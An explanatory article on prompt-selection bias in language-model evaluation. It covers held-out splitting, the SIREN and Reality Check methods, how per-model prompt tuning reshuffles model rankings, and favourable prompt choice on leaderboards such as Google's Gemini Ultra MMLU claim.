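*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) explains held-out reporting to social scientists who use a model to label texts. In its running example, students describe a study goal for the coming week, and the model rates how specific each goal is, from 0 to 2. With an early prompt, the model matched the expert rating on three of ten dialogues and was one point too high on the other seven. In its written reasoning for one of those seven,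 the model gave credit for the goal being measurable and actionable, which the rating should ignore. Revising the prompt raised agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.22 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The second figure is the result of reading mistakes and rewriting the prompt to remove them, so it is a poor guide to new dialogues. Fang and colleagues recommend dividing the labelled examples into three parts:

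1. **Explore (10–20%).** The researcher inspects mistakes and revises prompts freely. Overfitting is acceptable here.
2. **Select (40–60%).** The researcher freezes the list of candidates, runs them all on the same examples and picks the best. After seeing these results, the researcher changes nothing.
3. **Evaluate (20–30%).** The researcher runs the chosen prompt on the remaining examples and reports the result.

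Using new questions for the last round of selection and reporting the winner's score on them removes only part of the bias. Hu and Tang show that the score is still too high on average, because the winner is chosen partly for scoring well by chance on those questions.

#### What it costs in precision

Reserving 25% of 400 labelled examples for the final evaluation gives a test set of 100. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.3 if all 400 were used.

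A single held-out score can therefore be further from the truth than the inflated score it replaces. Suppose 16 prompts are equally good and any two disagree on 15% of the questions. By the formula in the previous section, the best score on all 400 examples is 2.4 points too high on average. Its typical error, including ordinary noise, is about 3.1 points, compared with 4.6 for the held-out score.

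The held-out score is still the better one to publish. It can be too high or too low, and the usual confidence interval is valid for it, whereas inflation from the prompt search always makes the result look better.

#### Repeated looks at the test set

All this assumes that the evaluator uses the test set only once. If the evaluator dislikes the final score, revises the prompt and tests again, the test set becomes another development set. With 100 questions, and any two prompts differing in correctness on 15% of them, reporting the best of four equally good prompts raises the score by 2.8 points on average.

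Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of tuning training settings, rather than prompts, on the test set. They trained 36,000 models for image and language tasks, with 30 random configurations per search. Choosing the configuration on the test set instead of a validation set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 points, with the largest increase on the smallest dataset. Tuning only one model this way moved it up the ranking for 18 of 40 models, but tuning all of them this way made only two pairs swap places.

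Those searches drew configurations at random. A prompt optimizer uses earlier results to write the next candidate, so it could overfit more.

More detailed feedback also makes reuse riskier. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) deliberately attacked four language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of systems that sent each question to one of two models at random, then used the feedback to build a final system. They measured how far the leaderboard's best score differed from the score on held-out questions. The 90th percentile of this gap averaged 4.1 points when the attacker saw only new overall records, and 8.4 points when the attacker also saw scores for each task. How often ordinary development causes such gaps is an open question.

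An evaluator who has to allow repeated tests can release less information. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, told AI research agents only whether each new model beat the best one so far. The agents did at least as well as with full scores. With so little feedback, it is also possible to bound the error. At the $j$-th improvement, the measured accuracy is off by at most

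$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}, \qquad N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, $T$ the maximum number of attempts, $N_j$ the number of possible feedback histories and $\delta_j$ the permitted chance that the bound fails.

With 5,000 questions and 50 attempts, the bound is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 200 questions, the bounds are 11.9 and 23.5 points. These are worst cases, but at 200 questions they are too loose to help choose between prompts. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) takes a similar approach for agents that revise themselves against one benchmark. The agents learn only whether a revision was accepted, and the method divides a fixed error allowance among all possible histories of accept-or-reject decisions.

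### Splitting the same questions many times

The result of a single split depends on which questions are used for scoring. Repeated splitting reduces this problem. The evaluator divides the questions at random many times, each time choosing a prompt on one part and scoring it on the other, and averages the scores. Every question is used for both choosing and scoring, but never for both in the same split.

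Zhang and colleagues developed a version called SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split EvaluatioN). It works like this:

1. The search ends, and the evaluator freezes a shortlist of candidates. The evaluator also needs a pool of questions that the search did not use.
2. The evaluator splits the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Each candidate's accuracy $s_k$ on the scoring half determines its weight,
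$$w_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{s_l/\tau}}.$$
This formula is called a softmax. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favor the best candidates.
4. The evaluator measures every candidate on the held-out half and takes the weighted average.
5. The evaluator repeats steps 2 to 4, ten times in the main experiments, and averages the results.
6. A bootstrap, which simulates drawing a different set of questions, gives the confidence interval. It calculates how much each question contributed to the estimate, both through the held-out scores and through the weights. It then multiplies these contributions by random numbers 2,000 times and measures how much the total varies. This needs no new model calls.

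SIREN weights the candidates instead of picking one winner because a single question can change the winner when two candidates are nearly tied. In simulations of near ties, 95% intervals based on a single winner contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. Intervals based on weights contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

#### How large was the bias?

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the Math and Law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They tuned prompts for 11 open models with random search and with DSPy, each at four budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, which gives 176 combinations of subject, model, search method and budget. The table shows how far three ways of reporting performance were from the paper's reference value, in percentage points, averaged over models and budgets.

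| Subject and tuner | Best score on all questions | Single winner, repeated splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.1 | +2.3 | 0.0 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.4 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Law, random search | +1.9 | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.0 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

The best score is 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than SIREN's own weighted average, computed over 100,000 splits of the same marks. Because that average is not the accuracy of the winning prompt, the difference is not a measure of how much reporting the best score inflates results.

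The difference matters because the experiments set $\tau$ to 1. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so the softmax gives nearly equal weights. Suppose one candidate has a true accuracy of 40% and nine others have 30%. The best candidate gets a weight of 10.9% instead of 10%, and the reference is 31.1%. Even a perfectly measured best score would then appear 8.9 points too high. Part of the gap in the table is therefore the real difference between the best candidate and the average one.

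The middle column supports this reading. Its method picks the best prompt on half of the questions and scores that prompt on the other half, so its scores have no selection bias, yet they are also above the reference. The best score is only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the score in the middle column. Some of that gap also reflects a real difference in prompt quality, because choosing on half of the questions finds slightly worse prompts.

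In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compared each method with a target that matches its own rule. The average absolute error was then 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both were right in 165 of 176 cases about whether the tuned prompt beat the default.

This comparison has the opposite weakness because it simulates new test sets by redrawing from the same questions and treats a prompt's average on those questions as its true accuracy. A prompt that happens to suit those questions keeps its advantage, so the 0.22 points do not measure how much the search overestimates accuracy on new questions. The winner's curse in this experiment was probably under 1 point, but neither comparison measures it directly.

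The better evidence for SIREN comes from a simulation in which all candidates were equally good, so all the methods were estimating the same value. With 50 candidates and 500 questions, the best score was 4.3 points too high, and the ordinary 95% interval around it contained the true value only 49% of the time. SIREN's intervals contained the true value 94–95% of the time.

#### What SIREN's estimate means in use

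At a temperature of 1, SIREN estimates the accuracy of picking almost at random from the shortlist. If the shortlisted prompts vary in quality, this estimate is too low for someone who will use the top one. With random search on Math at the smallest budget, the single-winner estimate from repeated splits was 4.6 points higher than SIREN's.

A lower temperature would bring the estimate closer to what such a user gets. A 2-point lead multiplies a candidate's weight by 2.7 at $\tau = 0.02$, but only by 1.02 at $\tau = 1$. But as the weight concentrates on a single candidate, the problem with near ties returns.

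SIREN also treats the shortlist as fixed, so it can't measure how much the outcome would vary if the optimizer ran again. Nested cross-validation can measure this by dividing the labelled examples into, say, five parts, running the entire search on four of them, testing the returned prompt on the fifth, and repeating the process until each part has been used for testing.

Fang and colleagues argue that this is less useful for prompts than in ordinary machine learning, because the model is fixed and a given prompt produces the same answers in every part. That is true of a fixed list of prompts, but an optimizer may return a different prompt when it gets different examples. Zhang and colleagues ran 20 complete searches this way for one model on Law. The returned prompts averaged 32.4% on unseen questions, and SIREN's estimates averaged 32.7%. So the two can agree, but one model and one subject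 are not enough to show that they usually do.

### Testing the best gain against chance

Sometimes there are no unused questions left, for instance because a paper has already compared dozens of prompts on the whole test set. It is still possible to ask whether the best prompt's gain is larger than luck would produce. Marchenko and Somov do this with White's Reality Check, a statistical test for the best of many candidates:

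1. Score the starting prompt and all $N$ alternatives on the same examples, and call the measured gain of alternative $i$ over the starting prompt $g_i$.
2. Draw a new test set of the same size from these examples, with replacement, and recompute every gain on it as $g_i^*$.
3. Calculate $g_i^* - g_i$ for each alternative. Subtracting the measured gain leaves only noise, as if no alternative were truly better than the starting prompt.
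4. Record the largest of these $N$ differences.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, here 4,000 times.

The average of the recorded values is the gain the best prompt would show by chance alone. The p-value is the share of recorded values at least as large as the best measured gain. Each draw uses the same examples for every prompt, so the test accounts for similar prompts making similar mistakes.

Marchenko and Somov applied the test to worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest balanced accuracy of any group. The groups are identities mentioned in a comment (CivilComments), genres (MultiNLI, the contradiction task) or languages (multilingual toxicity). Gains are in percentage points.

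| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best measured gain | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Average best gain by chance | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Gain that chance exceeds 5% of the time | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| p-value | 0.74 | 0.014 | 0.13 |

Only the MultiNLI gain passed. On CivilComments, chance alone produced a gain at least as large as the best prompt's in about three of every four draws. A real gain of 2 or 3 points could easily have failed too, so this does not prove that the prompts are all equally good. But balanced accuracy over the whole test set is more precise, and by that measure the best gain was 0.7 points, compared with 0.8 by chance.

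A measured gain that passes the test can still be overstated. The winning prompt's score can't be inflated by more than the largest lucky error among all the prompts tried, so on average the overstatement is at most about the gain expected from chance alone. For MultiNLI, this suggests a real gain of roughly 2.4 to 3.8 points.

The pool has to include every prompt scored on these examples, because leaving out the unsuccessful ones lowers the chance figure. Small edits are also a poor substitute for the real candidates. The optimizers' prompts produced different answers from the starting prompt about twice as often as one-line edits did, so a threshold estimated from the edits was too low on all three benchmarks.

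#### How the worst group can hide a real gain

Worst-group accuracy can also understate an improvement. Amharic was the worst language with the starting prompt, and one of the two prompts that significantly improved accuracy on Amharic comments raised it from 72.1% to 78.2%. But accuracy on German fell slightly, within the noise, to 74.5%, which made German the worst language. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant.

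This error can go in only one direction, because the new minimum is never higher than the new accuracy of the group that started out worst. The gain in the minimum is therefore at most that group's gain. Marchenko and Somov recommend reporting both gains. The choice of measure can change which prompt looks best, since the other of these two prompts gained less on Amharic but raised the minimum more (by 3.4 points).

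The minimum over groups is also noisy, because each group contains only part of the test. On the three benchmarks, the best prompt's gain from chance was about three times as large in worst-group accuracy as in balanced accuracy over the whole test. When Marchenko and Somov divided the MultiNLI examples into ten random groups, the number of optimizer prompts with a significant gain fell from 17 of 22 to none, although the predictions were the same.

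### Which remedy to use

| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| There are several hundred labelled examples to spare | Choose on one part and report once on the rest |
| Labels are scarce and the shortlist is fixed | Repeated splits, with a single winner or a low temperature if one prompt will go into use |
| The claim is about an optimizer, not one prompt | Nested cross-validation that reruns the whole search |
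| All the examples have already helped choose the prompt | Reality Check on every prompt tested |
| Developers will keep testing against the same set | Thousands of questions, with feedback only on whether the best score improved |

The Reality Check is the least useful of these methods for someone who needs to know how accurate a prompt is, because it only tests whether there is a gain. If the prompt matters enough, labelling 200 new examples is usually better. Repeated splitting and the Reality Check both require the mark for every question under every candidate prompt, including rejected ones, so the evaluator should save these marks during the search.

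## Comparing models: one prompt for all, or the best prompt for each

Someone who compares models can give them all the same prompt (shared-prompt evaluation) or each model a prompt chosen for it (per-model evaluation). The two methods estimate different quantities, so they can produce different winners even with unlimited test questions, as they do on dataset 1 of the invented example. It is less clear how often this happens with real models, and which comparison is fairer.

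### How much tuning changes the ranking

*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models from 2024 before and after optimizing the instruction separately for each. The researchers, most of them at the software company SAP, withheld the models' names. They used three public benchmarks and five of SAP's own datasets. The optimizer, TextGrad, resembles ProTeGi. GPT-4o criticized and rewrote each instruction, and the program kept a rewrite only if it scored higher on up to 100 validation examples.

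They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. If $C$ pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

with a small correction for ties. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Five models make only ten pairs, so each pair that changes order lowers $\tau$ by 0.2.

| Dataset | Test examples | $\tau$ | Top model before | Top model after |
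|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | 0.11 | B | D |
| OpenbookQA (science questions) | 500 | −0.11 | C | B |
| MMLU (five subjects) | 833 | 0.40 | C | B |
| Text-to-SQL (database requests) | 56 | 0.00 | C | E |
| Routing of user requests | 158 | 0.95 | B and C | B |
| Product help | 61 | 0.53 | A and D | A |
| Product advice | 74 | −0.40 | C | E |
| Data from delivery notes | 96 | 0.40 | D | D |

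The mean is 0.23, which means about four in ten pairs change order. Sadjoli and colleagues conclude that anyone choosing a model for an application should first optimize the prompt for each candidate.

The advice is reasonable, but optimization is probably not the only reason for the low correlation. On GSM8K, the five starting scores ranged from 80.7% to 85.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If two models disagree on 15% of the questions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.6 points. So the starting order was mostly noise, and even a second test with the same prompts might have changed it a lot. The help and advice datasets are much smaller, and the Text-to-SQL test set includes the examples used for optimization.

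Sadjoli and colleagues also ran each optimization only once, so they could not measure how much the final rankings would vary between runs. For two unrelated rankings of five models, $\tau$ has a standard deviation of 0.41, so its value for any one dataset is weak evidence of how well the rankings agree.

Some of the largest gains came from fixing the format of the answers. On the delivery notes, Model B's score rose from 24.6% to 73.1%, which moved it from last place to second, while the other four models kept their order. In the researchers' example, Model B had previously returned empty values. On GSM8K, Model D had solved a problem about trees correctly but ended its reply with "91 trees left after 10 years", and the scoring rule took the last number, 10, as the answer. With the optimized instruction to put the answer prominently at the end, Model D's GSM8K score rose from 81.3% to 93.0%.

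Such gains matter to a company whose software needs a particular format, but fixing the scoring rule would have been a simpler way to compare mathematical ability.

#### One better prompt for everyone

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, did a similar study with named models and larger test sets. They tested six models on seven HELM benchmarks, using five prompting methods. The table shows the average accuracy over all models and benchmarks.

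| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| HELM's default prompt, without step-by-step reasoning | 60.5 |
| The same instruction in DSPy's layout | 61.4 |
| The same layout with step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 |
| Reasoning plus demonstrations or instructions found by an optimizer (average of two methods) | 66.3 |

The study's main result is an average gain of 6 points with the best-performing prompt. The optimizers never used the test questions, but Aali and colleagues picked the best method for each model by its test score. This selection made little difference to the average. The best method for each model averaged 66.6%, 0.4 points more than using step-by-step reasoning for every model.

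The rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks, but they also changed on the same five when every model got the shared step-by-step prompt. So the study is good evidence that HELM's default prompt affects the rankings, but weaker evidence that each model needs its own prompt.

The changes were also fairly small. Six models make 15 pairs on each of the seven benchmarks, or 105 in total, and 13 of these changed order between the default prompt and the best method, for an average $\tau$ of about 0.75. In all 13, the two models' 95% intervals overlapped under the default prompt, the best method, or both. Many of these changes could therefore be chance, although overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal, especially when they answer the same questions. The order of the six models by average score over the seven benchmarks did not change.

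However, several large gaps closed. On MedCalc-Bench, where the model calculates a medical value from a patient's notes, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0% with the default prompt. With a prompt to reason step by step, o3 Mini scored 34.2% and Claude 35.3%. o3 Mini probably gained little because it is a reasoning model, which works through a problem whether or not the prompt asks for it. Much of its 13-point lead therefore came from a default prompt that did not let Claude do the same.

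### Shared prompts are not neutral

A shared prompt treats all models alike only in that they receive the same text. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) ranked 12 models under 26 configurations of the evaluation software, applying each configuration to every model. Gemma4-31b came first in 16 configurations, Qwen3-14b in eight, and Llama3.3-70b and Mixtral-8x7b in one each. Mixtral was eleventh in the reference configuration.

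Mixtral's rise came with a change to likelihood scoring, which also dropped Gemma to ninth or tenth place. The largest changes in rank therefore reflect scoring more than prompt wording, and some models ranked first by very narrow margins. But an evaluator could defend any of these configurations as a fair setup for all the models.

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) traced one reversal in model ranking to whether the prompt included solved examples. They tested models on 2,365 school science questions, averaging each score over four wordings and four orders of the answer options. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no solved examples, but Qwen led by 16.6 points when two were placed before every question. Both gaps were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

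The researchers had presented the examples in the same layout to every model, which lowered the accuracy of one of them, Llama. The drop disappeared when they presented the examples as earlier turns of a conversation instead.

Averaging over the zero-shot and two-shot prompts puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points, which hides that Llama is the better model without examples. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons across four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them.

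#### Rankings in a card game

Prompts can also affect rankings in games, where models respond to each other's moves. In *MEMO*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, play one another at Kuhn Poker, a simplified poker game with three cards. They repeated the tournament with five prompts they describe as nearly equivalent, and two models' relative ranking often reversed from one prompt to another.

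All five prompts gave the same rules and permitted moves but differed greatly in style. One cast the player as a gladiator and called a bet an assault "with 1 chip of devastating force". Another described a relaxed game with friends, and the other three used the themes of a computer system, a temple and a spy mission. A model could reasonably bet more aggressively when given the gladiator prompt. The result shows that framing can change a ranking, but it is weak evidence about the effect of small changes in wording.

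Luck may also explain some of the reversals. In the study's main experiments, GPT-4o-mini played five games with its default prompt, and the standard deviation between runs averaged 45% of its win rate. The researchers would need to repeat the poker tournament several times under each prompt to separate the prompt's effect from this variation.

#### Evidence that rankings can be stable

Other studies find smaller effects. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models under a generic, a standard and a more specific prompt. When models were ranked by overall score, the mean $\tau$ between prompts was 0.68, so about one pair of models in six changed order. Individual models moved by up to seven places. But a typical model's score varied by only 0.034 between prompts, while the best and worst models differed by 0.242. The order changed mostly in the middle of the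 ranking, and the top and bottom groups stayed separate.

The study of 58 rating prompts, *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores*, likewise found that the choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of prompt. For most pairs of models, though, how well a prompt worked for one was only weakly correlated with how well it worked for the other. A shared prompt is therefore usually good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but it is a poor basis for ranking models only a point or two apart.

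### Two ways that best scores mislead

Giving each model its best prompt removes the disadvantage of a badly suited template, but it creates other problems.

#### Unequal spread

Suppose that two models both average 70% over a large pool of plausible prompts. The steady model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point between prompts, and the variable model's has a standard deviation of 4. If an evaluator tries $k$ random prompts and can measure accuracy perfectly, the expected best score is

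$$70 + s\,c(k),$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation and $c(k)$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws, as before.

| Prompts tried | Steady model | Variable model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 74.1 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 71.8 | 77.1 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 72.5 | 80.0 | 7.5 |

The variable model appears better, and its lead grows as the evaluator tries more prompts. Comparing the models on the worst of 16 prompts would reverse the result, with the steady model at 68.2% and the variable one at 62.9%. Even if the steady model averaged 72%, the variable model would have a higher expected best score once the evaluator tried three prompts.

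The lead of about 5 points is real for someone who will try 16 prompts and use the best, but misleading for someone who will write only one, since the two models are equally good on average and the one whose scores vary more between prompts is riskier.

With a limited test set, part of such a lead can also be due to chance. A model that changes its answers more often between prompts has noisier scores, and so a larger winner's curse. Suppose two models are tested on 200 questions, and all the prompts are equally good for each model. If any two prompts disagree on 5% of the questions for one model and 30% for the other, the score of the best of 16 prompts will be too high by 2.0 points on average for the first model and 4.8 points for the second. Scoring the chosen prompts on fresh questions removes only this part of the lead.

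#### Unequal effort

Suppose that the two models are identical, but the evaluator tunes the prompt for only one of them. If the tuned model gets the best of 16 prompts from the earlier example and the other gets an average prompt, the tuned model would appear to score 4.5 points higher. It would still score 2.8 points higher on fresh questions, because a clean test set can't correct for unequal tuning.

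This can easily happen when researchers compare a new result with scores from a public leaderboard. Aali and colleagues used MIPROv2 to raise Qwen3-4B's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 65.4% with DSPy's basic prompt to 78.8%. They note that the higher score slightly exceeds DeepSeek-R1's 78.4% on HELM's public leaderboard and approaches GPT-4o's 81.7%. They present this to illustrate how much a prompt can change a small model's apparent standing. It isn't evidence that Qwen3-4B follows instructions better than DeepSeek-R1, because DeepSeek-R1 did not get the same optimization.

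Giving every model the same prompt doesn't make a comparison equal if someone developed that prompt using only one of the models, because the effort went into that model alone. Xie and colleagues optimized a prompt and a set of strategy notes for GPT-4o-mini, then gave them to two other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite improved in all three games tested. Grok 4 Fast gained 23.3 points in a negotiation game but lost 8.0 and 6.0 points in two card games that it had already played well.

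### Which comparison is fairer?

The practical case for a shared prompt is strong because it requires no search and the evaluator can publish one short prompt that anyone can rerun. A new model can join the leaderboard without new searches for the old ones. Developers also can't improve their model's position by submitting a better prompt. HELM's developers, quoted by Aali and colleagues, add that simple prompts encourage the development of models that do not need "model-specific incantations". If a model needs an elaborate prompt to do well, most of its users will never see that performance.

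Cost is a weaker argument against finding the best prompt for each model than it used to be. Aali and colleagues spent less than $10 on their most expensive optimization run, but they used short questions. A search on tasks that take an agent hours would cost far more. Each search also needs labelled examples that are kept out of the final test.

The main objection to a shared prompt is that it gives an advantage to models whose usual way of responding fits it. HELM's default prompt favored o3 Mini on the medical calculations, and the layout of the two examples lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score. An evaluator can avoid some of this bias without tuning the prompt for each model, by letting every model reason and using a scoring rule that accepts any clear answer.

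Evaluating each model with its own best prompt is closer to what companies do when they build a product. They adapt the prompt to whichever model they buy, so they need to know how well each model does with a prompt adapted to it. Sadjoli and colleagues call this an application-centric evaluation, in which the prompt is one more thing to optimize.

When each model gets its own optimized prompt, its score also depends on the optimizer. In the chess study by Lesort and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 with SIMBA but stayed behind both when all three models used GEPA. On MMLU-Pro, Aali and colleagues got 75.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 68.7% for GPT-4o with MIPROv2. With GEPA, GPT-4o scored higher, at 73.2% to Gemini's 69.5%.

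A prompt optimizer can also lower a model's accuracy. When Sadjoli and colleagues used MIPRO to choose both instructions and demonstrations, Model A's accuracy on OpenbookQA fell from 97.4% with random demonstrations to 85.4%, and Model C's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.7% to 82.3%. Reporting these lower scores as the models' optimized performance would be unfair to both, since a developer would have kept the old prompt.

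The model that writes the prompts may also affect the comparison. In Sadjoli and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrote the instructions for all five models and also graded the answers on the help and advice datasets. The search could therefore favor instructions that lead to answers GPT-4o scores highly, and some models may adapt to its scoring more easily than others. Sadjoli and colleagues did not test this.

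The better choice depends on who will use the result. A shared prompt suits a public leaderboard that many people consult for different purposes, as long as the prompt allows reasoning and the scoring is not too strict. A company choosing between two or three models for one task should tune a prompt for each model, using its own examples and the optimizer it would use in practice.

### Equal budgets, one optimizer and both scores

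A possible compromise is to use the same optimizer for every model, give each search the same budget, and report each model's score before and after optimization. This prevents the most obvious form of unequal effort, but the evaluator still has to decide what counts as the same budget.

Lesort and colleagues ran each optimizer with its recommended settings and did not equalize the budgets. Their measurements of the starting prompt show how much the definition would matter:

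| Per call, starting prompt | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output tokens | 461 | 1,955 |
| Cost of 1,000 calls | $0.17 | $1.92 |
| Calls for $10 | about 59,000 | about 5,200 |

With an equal number of calls, both models can test the same number of candidates on the same number of questions. With an equal number of tokens, Flash Lite gets about four times as many calls as the other model, and with equal spending it gets 11 times as many. Equal calls and equal labelled examples seem best for a scientific comparison, because they equalize the main causes of the winner's curse. Equal spending makes sense for a buyer with a fixed budget.

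Using one optimizer for every model doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Jev 1.13 could not use SIMBA, because SIMBA needs to vary the temperature and Jev has no temperature setting. An evaluator can reduce the dependence on one method by running two or three optimizers for each model and choosing the prompt that scores best on development questions. The default prompt should be one of the candidates, so that a failed search does not lower a model's score. All of these runs count toward the tuning budget.

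The evaluator should also repeat each search and average the scores on fresh questions across the runs, to estimate what a new user would get from the same procedure. Reporting only the best run would again compare the models by their highest scores.

Reporting both scores is the most useful part of the compromise, because either score alone can hide that the better model depends on the prompt. In the chess study, Luna beats Flash Lite with the starting prompt but loses to it with SIMBA. Someone who will use a one-line instruction should prefer Luna for accuracy, while someone who will run SIMBA might prefer Flash Lite.

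Reporting two scores also requires a rule for choosing an overall winner. Li and Ni propose one for zero-shot and few-shot results that works equally well here. For each pair of models, the evaluator calculates a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy under each condition and widens it to account for all the comparisons on the benchmark. A model wins only if it is significantly ahead under every condition. To check for false winners, Li and Ni compared models with themselves, using different halves of the prompt configurations. Their rule produced a false winner in 3.6% of these comparisons, while averaging the conditions produced one in 18.7%.

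The rule will often give no winner, especially on small test sets. The results for o3 Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet show how it would work, although the published intervals are for each model's score and not for the difference. On MedBullets, a set of medical exam questions, o3 Mini leads by 81.2% to 64.9% with the default prompt and by 82.5% to 72.7% with each model's best method. The intervals do not overlap in either case, so o3 Mini is the likely winner. On MedCalc-Bench, its lead with the default prompt is just as clear, but the models are practically tied with their best methods. The evaluator should then report that o3 Mini is better with the default prompt, and that the results show no clear difference with each model's best method.

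## Disclosing the prompt and detecting a favourable choice

Correcting for prompt selection requires information that only the evaluator has, such as how many prompts the evaluator tried and how the rejected ones scored. Readers usually see one score per model, but they can check whether it came from an unusually good prompt by running the model with other reasonable prompts and seeing where the published score falls among the results.

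### A leaderboard where developers set their own prompts

*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) ran this check on embedding models. Software uses the output of these models to compare texts by meaning, for example to find passages relevant to a search. Many newer embedding models take a short instruction along with the text. MTEB, the main benchmark for embedding models, scores each model with one prompt per task, which the model's developers may supply.

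The study covered six open models with up to 0.6 billion parameters and 11 English tasks in search, classification, clustering and text similarity. Three language models each wrote 15 prompts per task. After removing near-duplicates, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen had about 40 prompts per task, averaging eight words each. One of the two researchers read 100 of the prompts and found them all acceptable. For the three models in the BGE family, prompts written by people mostly gave similar scores.

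For most models, the published scores tended to be above the median over these prompts, but some were far too low. The BGE models' published scores were near the bottom of the range on three tasks, including tweet sentiment classification, probably because their published prompt is "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:" on every task, even those that don't involve search.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen then asked how far the choice of prompts could move a model in the ranking. In the milder case, one model got its best prompt on each task and the other five kept their published prompts. A developer could do this when submitting a model to the leaderboard. BGE-large rose from fifth place to third.

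That rise is uncertain. When Kostiuk and Enevoldsen resampled the tasks and prompts 1,000 times, BGE-large's average rank improved from 4.05 with its published prompts to 3.9 with its best ones, but the model it had overtaken still ranked higher on average. The best prompts were the ones that scored highest on the test data, so part of the gain is probably the winner's curse. The average ranks of the top three models did not change when they switched to their best prompts.

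In the extreme case, one model gets its best prompts and the other five get their worst. Any of the six could then come first, even BGE-small, which was last with the published prompts. No developer could do this on the leaderboard, because each sets the prompt only for their own model, but it could happen in a paper whose writers run all the models themselves. Most of the change in ranking comes from giving the competitors bad prompts, so readers of such a paper should check those prompts at least as closely as the winner's.

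#### Why nobody has to cheat

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen use the term "prompt hacking" for reporting a single favourable prompt while following all the rules and leaving the model unchanged. They compare it to p-hacking, where researchers try several analyses and report one that gives a significant result.

A developer can choose a favourable prompt, and fail to disclose that choice, without meaning to. For example, a developer might try a prompt on a new model, get poor results, change the wording repeatedly and keep the version that works best. Each step is ordinary debugging, and by the time the model is released, the developer thinks of that version as the model's prompt rather than the best of ten. This inflates the score as much as deliberate selection would.

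A published score above the median is therefore weak evidence about anyone's motives. It doesn't even prove that anyone searched for a better prompt, because the developer may have trained the model with that exact instruction, which should then do better than someone else's wording.

A single task is also weak evidence, because a prompt drawn at random from the pool would land in the top 5% on one task in twenty. Several tasks give stronger evidence. Prompts drawn at random for 11 independent tasks would be above the median on nine or more only about 3% of the time. A reader who finds this pattern can conclude that the published prompts are favourable, but only the developer can explain how they were chosen.

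### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

When Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) wrote in *Introducing Gemini* that the largest, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts. The benchmark's creators had estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%. Google's product page later showed Gemini Ultra's score beside 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, with a footnote about the different prompting techniques.

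OpenAI had reported GPT-4's 86.4% with five solved examples in the prompt. Gemini's 90.0% came from a new method called uncertainty-routed chain of thought. The model writes 32 reasoned answers to each question. If enough of them agree, the software takes the most common one. Otherwise, it takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability without any reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using validation questions.

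Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), includes scores for both models under four methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7 | 86.4 | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Most probable answer, no reasoning | 84.0 | 84.2 | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| 32 reasoned answers | 85.0 | about 87.3 | GPT-4 by about 2.3 |
| 32 reasoned answers with uncertainty routing | 90.0 | 87.3 | Gemini by 2.7 |

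Gemini leads under only one method, the one Google introduced. The claim that it beats human experts depends on the same method. Even with that method, its lead over GPT-4 is 2.7 points, smaller than the 3.6 in the headline comparison.

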